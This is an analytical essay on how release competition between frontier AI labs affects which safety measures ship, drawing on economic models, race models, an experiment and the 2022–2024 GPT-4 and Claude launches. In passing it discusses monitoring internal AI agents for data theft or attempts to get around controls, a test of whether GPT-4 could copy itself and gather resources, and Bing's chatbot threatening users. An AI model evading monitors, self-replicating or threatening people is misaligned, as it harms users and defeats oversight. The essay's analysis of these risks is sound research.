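# How release competition shapes which AI safety measures ship, and when

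## Launch pressure, safety measures and what outsiders can see

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. The most capable are called frontier models. Before releasing a new one, the developer tests it and adds safety measures. A mitigation is any measure meant to lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, scanning conversations for signs of weapons work, or guarding its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. The developer decides which mitigations must be ready on launch day, which can follow, and which to leave out, and it considers its rivals when deciding. Release competition is the pressure to launch sooner because of what a rival has launched or is about to launch. It may change launch dates. The question to settle is whether it also influences which mitigations get built.

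Anyone with an internet connection can ask a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen and see it refuse, and a reporter can quickly try the same request on three rival products and publish the results. But customers cannot see how well, or even whether, a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally. These are models that run code and use tools with little supervision, and a developer can monitor them for data theft or attempts to get around controls. In August 2026, weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI disclosed a gap in its own monitoring. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored all the training runs and other internal model use that involved tools. No user could have noticed the gap. Closing it also took substantial computing power, since OpenAI said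 that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as the monitored models themselves.

Users and reporters can notice or test whether a chatbot blocks a request, but outsiders can hardly check how a company monitors its internal agents. The suspicion is that a company short of time will finish the visible safety work and let the hidden work slip, since nobody outside will complain about the hidden part until something goes wrong. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that firms investing heavily in mitigation may fall behind faster ones, for instance by losing market share while they run extra tests. That point concerns the amount of safety work rather than the mix. A company could spend more on safety every year while shifting the money toward visible measures.

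### The pace of releases

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a dataset with a release date for each model it scores. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed on February 17 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19. Between February 5 and May 19, the three companies released at least eight leading models, not counting miniature versions. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in a little over five months, with gaps of 28, 56, 28 and 49 days between numbered releases.

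*The Release Clock*, a personal newsletter by Segreto, counts flagship releases from seven labs: 8 in 2023 (starting in March, with GPT-4), 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025, and 23 in the first half of 2026, or about one every eight days. What counts as a flagship is a judgment call, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. A shorter gap doesn't always mean a more rushed launch, because a model that improves modestly on its predecessor can reuse much of the earlier safety work, and a company with several teams can prepare two models at once.

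### A launch, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a usable guide to what happens before a launch. It is a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI uses it to track three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it opens new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

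Training a model produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model. A company's first chance to save time is to test an early checkpoint while training continues and then ship a later one, hoping that the test results still apply.

OpenAI runs every covered model through automated tests that serve as proxies for dangerous capabilities, with thresholds it sets in advance. Slower "deep dives" can follow, in which experts attack the model by hand or laboratory scientists check whether its advice works in experiments. OpenAI relies on the automated tests partly because it expected to deploy better models more often and wanted methods that could keep up with the "faster cadence". If a model stays below the thresholds, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action, so the deep dive, which takes longest, is optional in most launches.

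An external evaluator, an outside body that tests a model before launch, may join at this point. OpenAI promises such testing if testers are available and it judges that the launch warrants it. A company in a hurry can also shorten the time those testers get.

Staff next list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each to a safeguard, estimate how well the safeguard works and record the remaining risk. OpenAI expected most launches to need few new safeguards beyond those already in place. Reusing safeguards is sensible engineering and saves weeks, but only new stress-testing can show whether an old filter still works against the users of a stronger model.

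The Safety Advisory Group then recommends a decision, company leaders make it, and a committee of the board oversees them. The advisory group commits to keeping its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risk. The board committee can slow a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes trial testimony by Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review.

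At or after launch, the developer publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish this kind of information for major deployments but sets no deadline, so publication can slip without delaying the product. Safety work continues after launch through monitoring, bans and patches. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated classifiers, human review and investigations among the company's post-launch tools, along with an incident response plan. The company has therefore not necessarily neglected a measure that arrives late. OpenAI argues in the framework that monitoring after launch may be a better defense against manipulation campaigns than any test before it, which is plausible because a campaign becomes visible across many accounts and over time.

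Some outside checks also come after a model's release. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 on March 12, five weeks after customers got the model. The version of the report that METR reviewed was dated February 11, six days after the launch.

A clause in OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival did, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. The argument for the clause is that one company's caution adds little safety once the same capability is available elsewhere. The objection is that every company can reason this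 way about the others, and protections could fall a long way even if each company stays slightly more protective than the least careful competitor. The conditions make official use of the clause easy to spot, but they do not address unofficial shortcuts at the earlier steps.

These safety checks all come before public launch, but a developer may use a model internally well before then. OpenAI has been moving its checks earlier. In September 2026 it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed in November, covers research, internal deployment, external deployment and incident response separately. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards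 after security incident* (2026), OpenAI said at that point that it monitored all internal uses involving tools.

### Visible, verifiable, required

The labels "visible" and "hidden" combine three questions: whether users can see the measure, whether outsiders can verify that it works, and whether it must be in place before launch. The last column of the table below follows OpenAI's 2025 framework.

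| Mitigation | Can users see it? | Can outsiders verify it? | Does launch wait for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes, at each refusal | Partly, by trying to break it | Yes, as a misuse safeguard at High in biology or cyber |
| Misuse classifiers (filters on requests and answers) | Yes, when they block something | Their existence, yes; their strength, hardly | Yes, on the same terms |
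| Parental controls | Yes | Mostly | No rule in the framework |
| Tests by external evaluators | No | Yes, where the testers may publish | Only if OpenAI finds that the launch warrants them |
| Security of the weights | No | Hardly | Yes, at High in any tracked area |
| Monitoring of internal agents | No | Rarely, and by agreement | The framework ties it to large-scale internal use, at High in cyber |
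| Long-term alignment research | No | Only through publications | No |

A user blocked by a misuse classifier knows that it exists, and a reporter can photograph the block, but neither learns how often a patient attacker gets through. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, yet vulnerable to some attacks. One successful attack proves that a filter has a hole, but even a hundred failed attacks are weak evidence that it has none, because the next attacker may be more skilled or have more time. A weak classifier can therefore have nearly the same public effect as a strong one, which is a problem for anyone who treats visible safety work as a sign of real safety.

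Customers never see the security of a model's weights, yet OpenAI requires it for every model at the High level. For High capability in AI research, it is the only safeguard the framework's guidelines require. Such a rule would be odd if companies cared only about appearances. But a requirement for hidden work is easier to satisfy on paper than one for visible work, because the company that sets the standard also judges whether it has met it. Bengio and colleagues note that outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, partly for lack of public information and partly because no standard external audit exists.

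Outsiders can see parental controls and check them fairly easily, but OpenAI's framework does not cover them. Harm to one teenager falls far below its threshold of thousands of casualties. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers lesser harms, but the formal checks required for launch do not.

Outsiders can inspect even internal monitoring to some extent. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw written reasoning. It also got non-public information about how the companies monitored their internal use of AI. The exercise was tied to a period of time rather than to a launch. The companies took part voluntarily, and the public can see METR's conclusions but only some of the material they are based on.

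### Four explanations

If visible safety measures do ship on time and hidden ones ship late, at least four reasons could explain it, and each would leave different evidence.

Signaling is the most cynical explanation, though it need not involve bad faith. Customers, journalists and officials reward the safety measures they can observe, so a company spends its limited time on those. If this is right, hidden work should slip first when a deadline tightens and recover after a leak or an accident reveals its absence. Costly signals deserve more credit because they would be too expensive for a company without real commitment. One example is giving up revenue by holding a model back. Researchers can use formal models of competition to work out when such signals are worth sending.

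The company may also sincerely believe that the visible measures matter most. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and a refusal that stops one of them from getting help with a weapon can prevent harm. If so, internal risk assessments should give the same reasons as the public statements, and the company should sometimes pay for hidden work that brings it no public credit. Kolter's two requests for delay and the 20% monitoring overhead are consistent with this explanation.

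If legal pressure drives safety measures instead, they should cluster around the dates when laws take effect and lawsuits arrive, and company documents should follow the wording of statutes. OpenAI says it designed its governance framework to meet the baseline requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, under which developers also have duties to publish. The effect of liability is less clear because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, harms from AI are often hard to trace to a particular design choice. Tracing is easier when there is a victim and a chat log, so companies that fear lawsuits would favor protections for users over precautions against diffuse or future harm. Companies would favor many of the same protections as signals, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

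The last possibility is that nothing biased the choice of measures, and they arrived in the same order as the risks and techniques. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. By September 2026 it had concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability and needed stronger safeguards. A company with no competitors might have followed the same sequence. If this explanation is right, companies should add the same measures at about the same level of capability, regardless of when their rivals launch. Its weakness is that companies set the thresholds themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic, OpenAI,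 Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels.

OpenAI's expansion of monitoring in August 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. The expansion followed an embarrassing incident, as signaling predicts, and coincided with the approach of Astra, as the order of risks predicts. It also came with a two-week pause in one kind of training, a real sacrifice that fits genuine concern. A record from before the incident showing whether staff had proposed the wider coverage, and how managers answered, would help.

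A company with no competitors might also prefer safety work that looks good to outsiders. To attribute this preference to release competition, one would want to see it grow at a given company as a rival's launch approaches and shrink when the pressure eases.

### Limits of the evidence

Outsiders can't tell whether a company skipped a safety measure or carried it out without disclosing it. If a system card doesn't mention internal monitoring, there may have been none, or lawyers or security staff may have preferred not to discuss it. This biases the inquiry toward the signaling explanation, because visible measures are always better documented. Safety rankings have the same problem. One such index comes from the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. According to Axios, the index relies largely on public policies, research and disclosures, along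 with a survey that five of the nine companies answered. A developer that protected its model weights extremely well but published nothing would score poorly.

Company statements are self-reports. OpenAI is the only source for the 20% monitoring figure and for the account of what the monitoring used to miss. The August post contains both boasts and admissions against interest, and such admissions deserve more weight.

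Former employees know things that outsiders cannot, but usually about one team, and they may hold grievances, own shares in the company or feel loyal to a new employer. Testifying under oath makes lying riskier, but it does not make a witness neutral, and lawyers choose the questions. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* while sitting on OpenAI's board and had reason to present its oversight as effective.

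External evaluators have fewer such interests, though they depend on companies for access. METR discloses that it let companies withdraw silently from its 2026 exercise, allowed them to redact non-public information, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which researchers would need to test the effects of release competition.

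Two rivals launching close together is weak evidence that one company's date moved the other's, because this often happens by chance. If Segreto's 23 launches were scattered at random over the 181 days from January to June 2026, at least two would fall on the same day about three times in four, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common in a classroom. Any given launch would have around a 58% chance of another within three days on either side. Companies also avoid weekends, which raises both probabilities. A message from before the launch, in which someone moves a test or a deadline and names the rival as the reason, would be much stronger evidence.

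## Why a hurried lab might favor visible safety work

### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a principal, such as an employer, who wants several things from an agent, such as a worker, but can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measurable task makes the agent work harder, but it also draws the agent's attention away from everything else. Factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces of worse quality, or neglect the machines. Supporters of paying teachers by their students' test scores expect them to work harder. The model shows how critics could be right that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

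In the simplest version, the agent divides time between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and an hour of work is equally tiring in either. If only the measured task pays, the agent spends no time on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless to the homeowner when the contractor neglects these unmeasured qualities entirely, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. The fee works because people willingly do some work without a bonus, and a contractor who earns the same either way will divide those hours as the homeowner asks.

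An AI lab is like the contractor, and its principals are customers, reporters and officials. They cannot agree on a fixed fee, because customers and reporters already reward visible mitigations through sales and headlines, whether or not anyone planned it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A lab could likewise give the safety work that outsiders can't see to a separate team with its own staff and computing power. That helps only if managers can't take the team's budget before a launch.

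The conflict also weakens when work on one task makes the other easier. A classifier that blocks customers' requests for help with weapons might, with some changes, also scan employees' use of the model. Rewarding the visible measure would then produce more of both. The two kinds of work conflict most when they need the same engineers, chips or days before launch.

### When a safety measure is informative

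Outsiders may reward visible safety work because they take it as a sign of work they can't see. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when this inference is sound. In his model, an employer can't tell how productive an applicant will be but can see the applicant's education. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Counting effort as well as money, y units of education cost the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

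Less productive applicants stay out of school if 1 > 2 − y*, and more productive ones attend if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. At y* = 1.5, a less productive applicant would net 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, while a more productive one would net 1.25 by studying. Education then sorts the applicants perfectly, even though in this example it doesn't make anyone more productive.

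Spence's "critical assumption" is that the signal costs less for those who have the quality in question. If education cost everyone y/2, both groups would study and the employer would learn nothing. Training a model to refuse an obvious request for bomb-making instructions is a weak signal because a careless lab can do it about as cheaply as a careful one. Holding back a finished model is much more expensive, but a careless lab might also do it because it lacks the chips to serve customers. The delay is informative only if it would have been less worthwhile for a lab that cared less about the risk. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have applied the idea of costly signals to AI labs.

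Spence limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. Frontier labs are few and launch repeatedly, so even a promise that is easy to make can be informative if breaking it would damage trust at the next launch. But a broken promise hurts a lab's reputation only if people find out about it, and broken promises about hidden work are the hardest to discover.

### A worked example

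The numbers in this example are an illustration, not an estimate for any company. A lab chooses v days of visible safety work and h days of hidden work before a launch. Each day delays the launch at a cost of c, and the lab maximizes

a·ln(1+v) + b·ln(1+h) − c(v+h).

Here a and b are the weights the lab puts on visible and hidden work. The logarithms make each further day worth less than the one before. One more day of visible work adds a/(1+v), so the lab stops when a/(1+v) = c, which gives v = a/c − 1. In the same way, h = b/c − 1. Neither can fall below zero. With a = 20 and b = 8, the lab chooses as follows:

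| Cost of a day's delay (c) | Visible days (v) | Hidden days (h) | Visible share of safety days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 7 | 73% |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0 | 100% |

Visible work loses more days, 17.5 against 7, because the lab started with more of it, but hidden work shrinks by a larger proportion and reaches zero first. If the weights are swapped, so that a = 8 and b = 20, the two middle columns swap too, and visible work is down to zero when delay costs 8 a day. A hurried lab therefore first eliminates whichever kind of work it values less, whether visible or hidden.

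The weight *a* can include customers' approval, protection from lawsuits and a sincere belief that refusals prevent harm. So seeing a lab cut its hidden work first isn't enough to tell whether it is signaling or sincerely believes the visible work matters more.

The shift toward visible work also depends on the formula's use of ln(1+v) and ln(1+h). With ln(v) and ln(h) instead, the solutions would be v = a/c and h = b/c, so haste would cut both kinds of work in the same proportion and the visible share would stay at 71%. Unlike ln(h), ln(1+h) lets the lab drop hidden work entirely at a limited loss. That is realistic for a research project with no deadline, but less so for a measure that a law or the lab's own safety framework requires before launch. For example, OpenAI's rule on securing the weights of High-capability models sets a minimum for one kind of hidden work.

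The example makes other simplifications. In practice, teams work in parallel, so a day of safety work often doesn't delay the launch by a day. Monitoring internal agents mostly uses computing power, as OpenAI's 20% figure suggests, and it continues after launch. The example also assumes that the lab knows exactly what each day of work is worth and that its rivals don't react to its choices, and it takes the cost of delay, c, as given.

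### Where the cost of delay comes from

Race models explain why delay puts a lab at a disadvantage when rivals are close. Most treat safety as a single quantity, so they address how much safety work a lab does but not which kind.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

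Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e, where e is enmity. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that expression exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving enmity in the two-team race removes the risk.

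Under the same formulas, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two fully hostile teams each learn their own skill, or both teams' skill. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

Models differ on the effect of additional competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. In their model, spreading the same resources over more firms shifts a larger share toward speed and makes catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of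 the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams also reduce risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because a weak, desperate team is then less likely to win. The number of frontier labs is therefore a poor guide to how hard each is racing.

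Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that rivalry can even produce restraint. Two firms choose how fast to improve their AI, from a standstill to a top speed of 1, while safety knowledge advances on its own at a speed g between 0 and 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

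- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and two firms level with the safety line cannot sustain pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety does.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a hazard of 0.9, which lies between them. A firm slightly ahead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down until its rival, which never slows, catches up, and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. So it races, even though two tied firms in the same situation would both earn more by pacing together.

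Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. Fudenberg and Koh let firms keep new capabilities internal for a fixed time before deployment, and at intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if that time is short. A longer delay lets a firm build a lead before its rival can react. Information raised the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams there choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can retaliate. Labs that launch every few weeks are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, so more openness about internal models would probably help.

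In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs progressing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months, and a common rule on how much computing power goes to research would lengthen that to 69 months. The labs race because arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize, and because each counts only part of the risk it creates. Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at racing speed. Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removing the two causes, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. With a starting chance of 25%, these figures fall to 69% and 44%.

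Gan describes these results as a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose the assumed amount of research. The comparison between policies is more useful than any single figure. In this model, slowing down lowers the risk far more than doing extra safety research at full speed. Raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk from 75% to about 54%, while the common rule on research lowers it to about 4%.

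In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so Gan expects labs to keep racing. The accord could still affect the mix of safety work, because audits let outsiders check work they otherwise couldn't. That would raise b in the worked example.

### People in a simulated race

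Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, and their main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 more points per round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

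The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The two main preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90% (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a 10% maximum risk, which differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this difference. A figure caption reports more unsafe play at higher risk, but the regression coefficients and the discussion indicate less.

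The headline findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after those predictions failed. The clearest is that, in a regression without interactions between the predictors, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. In the preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the ratio was about 1.3 and was not quite statistically significant. Some of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than one player reacting to the other.

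The evidence for "falling behind" in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. That result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated relationship reversed, and leaders were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against treating these associations as causal.

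The experiment can't show that competition reduces safety, because every pair competed under the same rules and nobody played without a rival. Participants played about ten rounds and risked only their own winnings, while a company can harm outsiders and has lawyers, a board and a reputation to consider. Behavior may also depend heavily on who is playing. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up with frontier language models in place of people, the models followed more extreme policies than the human players had.

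Each participant could also see the other's choices and accumulated risk. A company can see that a rival has launched without a system card, but it usually can't see that the rival has skipped internal monitoring. If companies copy each other's shortcuts, cuts to visible safety work should therefore spread more easily than cuts to hidden work, which is a reason to doubt that competition always protects visible measures.

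### How competition could raise safety spending

Competition can also make companies spend more on safety. A business won't keep paying for a chatbot that insults its customers or leaks their files, so a guardrail that keeps a model on task is both a product feature and a safety measure. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) accepts that labs may have a profit motive for safety if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation. But he still worries that fierce competition distorts this calculation, and wants antitrust law to leave labs room to cooperate on safety.

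Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces and liability together give companies good reason to prevent small accidents and those involving their own products, but work much less well for catastrophic accidents that don't come through a product sale. The people harmed may not be customers who could switch to a rival, and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. A disaster at one lab could also damage the whole industry's reputation, so each lab bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in concluding that catastrophic risks need insurance, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

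Competition could thus raise both the cost of delay and the weight on visible safety. In the worked example, suppose a rival's launch raises c from 2 to 4, and reporters' comparisons of the two products raise a from 20 to 48. Visible work then grows from 9 days to 11 and hidden work falls from 3 days to 1, so the total stays at 12 days. The lab could truthfully say that competition hadn't reduced its total safety work, even though hidden work had fallen by two-thirds.

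Some hidden safety work protects the company itself, so a hurried lab should be less likely to cut it than this example implies. A lab whose weights are stolen may lose its most valuable asset to a competitor, and stronger competition makes the theft more damaging. An internal agent that deletes code or leaks secrets hurts its own developer first. Companies have commercial reasons to guard against both, even if customers don't notice.

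Long-term alignment research gives a company much less private benefit than visible safety work. Trout expects companies to do too little safety research because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. Rivals can read the published results without paying for the work. A hurried lab that cut whatever brought it the least private return would probably start with long-term alignment research.

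## GPT-4, Claude and OpenAI's long-term safety team, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each trained a language model stronger than any available to the public, and each held it back for months. Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August. Both models launched on March 14, 2023. It is harder to establish how the companies treated safety work that the public couldn't see in those years, and for OpenAI most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit and a resignation.

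### Two models held back

OpenAI wrote on GPT-4's launch page that it had spent six months making the model safer, but in the system card accompanying the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) it put the time at eight months. More than 50 outside experts tried to get harmful answers out of the model, and OpenAI used their findings to train it to refuse. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI warned in the system card that its mitigations were "limited and remain brittle" in some cases.

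Most of this work counts as visible because users would encounter it as refusals. One exception was a test of whether early versions of the model could copy themselves to new machines and gather resources without human help. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, ran the test and found them ineffective at it. Almost no customers were asking about this in 2022, so the test is hard to explain as marketing.

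OpenAI also wrote in the GPT-4 system card that racing between developers could lower safety standards, and gave this as one reason for waiting eight months before launch. It had hired forecasters to predict how the way it launched GPT-4 would affect the race. They expected thatваiting another six months and publicizing the launch more quietly would slow the race down. OpenAI launched in March and did not explain how far the forecasts had influenced the date. Still, it treated competition as a reason to wait, whereas a simple race model predicts that competition makes developers release sooner.

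The wait ended before GPT-4's official launch, though. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, opened a preview of a new Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, and confirmed five weeks later that it had been running on an early version of GPT-4 from the start. Within days of the preview's opening, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them.

OpenAI had also released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, while it was still testing GPT-4. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had feared rivals would release their own chatbots before GPT-4, and that staff prepared ChatGPT in about two weeks. If he is right, worry about rivals directly brought this launch forward. ChatGPT had no system card of its own. It ran on a model related to ones that paying customers already had, so OpenAI could reasonably have thought the added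 risk was small. One could argue that releasing this weaker model reduced some of the pressure to release GPT-4 and protected its months of testing.

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had decided to use Claude for safety research before offering it to the public, and that it began deploying Claude once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. This restraint applied only to release, and the company never promised to stay behind in training. It argued that some safety methods work only on large models and that the most serious problems might appear only in very capable ones, so a cautious lab has to build such systems to study them.

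### Reading the delays as signals

*Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET, uses GPT-4 and Claude as a case study in costly signals. It distinguishes four ways a signal can cost its sender something. A public commitment ties the sender's hands, because backing down is embarrassing. Sunk costs are incurred at the start, whatever happens later. Installment costs are incurred over time. Reducible costs are also incurred at the start, but the sender can recover them, as a lab might if its interpretability research also improved its products.

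CSET classed the Claude delay as an installment cost. Anthropic lost revenue it could not recover for every month without a product, and by accepting that loss it showed that it wanted to avoid setting off the kind of corner-cutting that followed ChatGPT. CSET judged GPT-4's system card a less successful sign of OpenAI's caution. Researchers welcomed it, but the earlier release of ChatGPT overshadowed it. Competitors had hurried to respond to ChatGPT, and Google set up a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews.

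One objection to the favorable reading of Claude is that it still seemed to be ahead of the public state of the art when Anthropic released it, as a commenter on a forum copy of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* pointed out. GPT-4 came out on the same day as Claude's March launch, which largely answers the objection for that launch, but not for the limited access that some users had in the months before.

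Money may also have mattered. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread about Anthropic's post, another commenter recalled that limited deployment began about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had been Anthropic's biggest funder, and about a month before Google invested. The commenter was working from memory, but the dates of the bankruptcy (November 2022) and of the first reports of Google's investment (February 2023) fit. The timing doesn't establish a motive, but it suggests that Anthropic had less to lose by delaying in 2022, when it had plenty of money and no customers, than it would now. In Spence's terms, a careless lab in the same position might also have waited, simply because it had no product ready to sell.

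In a fundraising document that TechCrunch described in April 2023, Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. That claim is harder to reconcile with a wish to avoid racing. It doesn't contradict the Claude decision, since a lab can race in training while holding back releases, but it means we can infer little about the rest of a company's plans from a delayed release.

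Toner was also not an independent judge, because she sat on OpenAI's board when CSET published the brief. Her position gave her inside knowledge and perhaps a grievance. According to the *New York Times*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that the brief criticized his company and flattered Anthropic, and told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried great weight. His reaction shows that he cared a good deal about how a think-tank brief ranked OpenAI's caution against a rival's.

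Anthropic explained its delay publicly in March 2023, when it was already deploying Claude. A company seeking credit from customers would have advertised the sacrifice during the delay. The delay therefore fits sincere concern somewhat better than signaling, although Anthropic's investors and recruits presumably knew about it earlier. Legal pressure explains little in either case, because no US law in 2022 required a lab to test a language model or publish a system card.

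### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review models before release. Users can't tell whether a model went through this review, so a skipped review is a good example of safety work being dropped where users can't see it. Two disputes over skipped reviews came up in the spring 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival lab xAI, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning their charitable mission.

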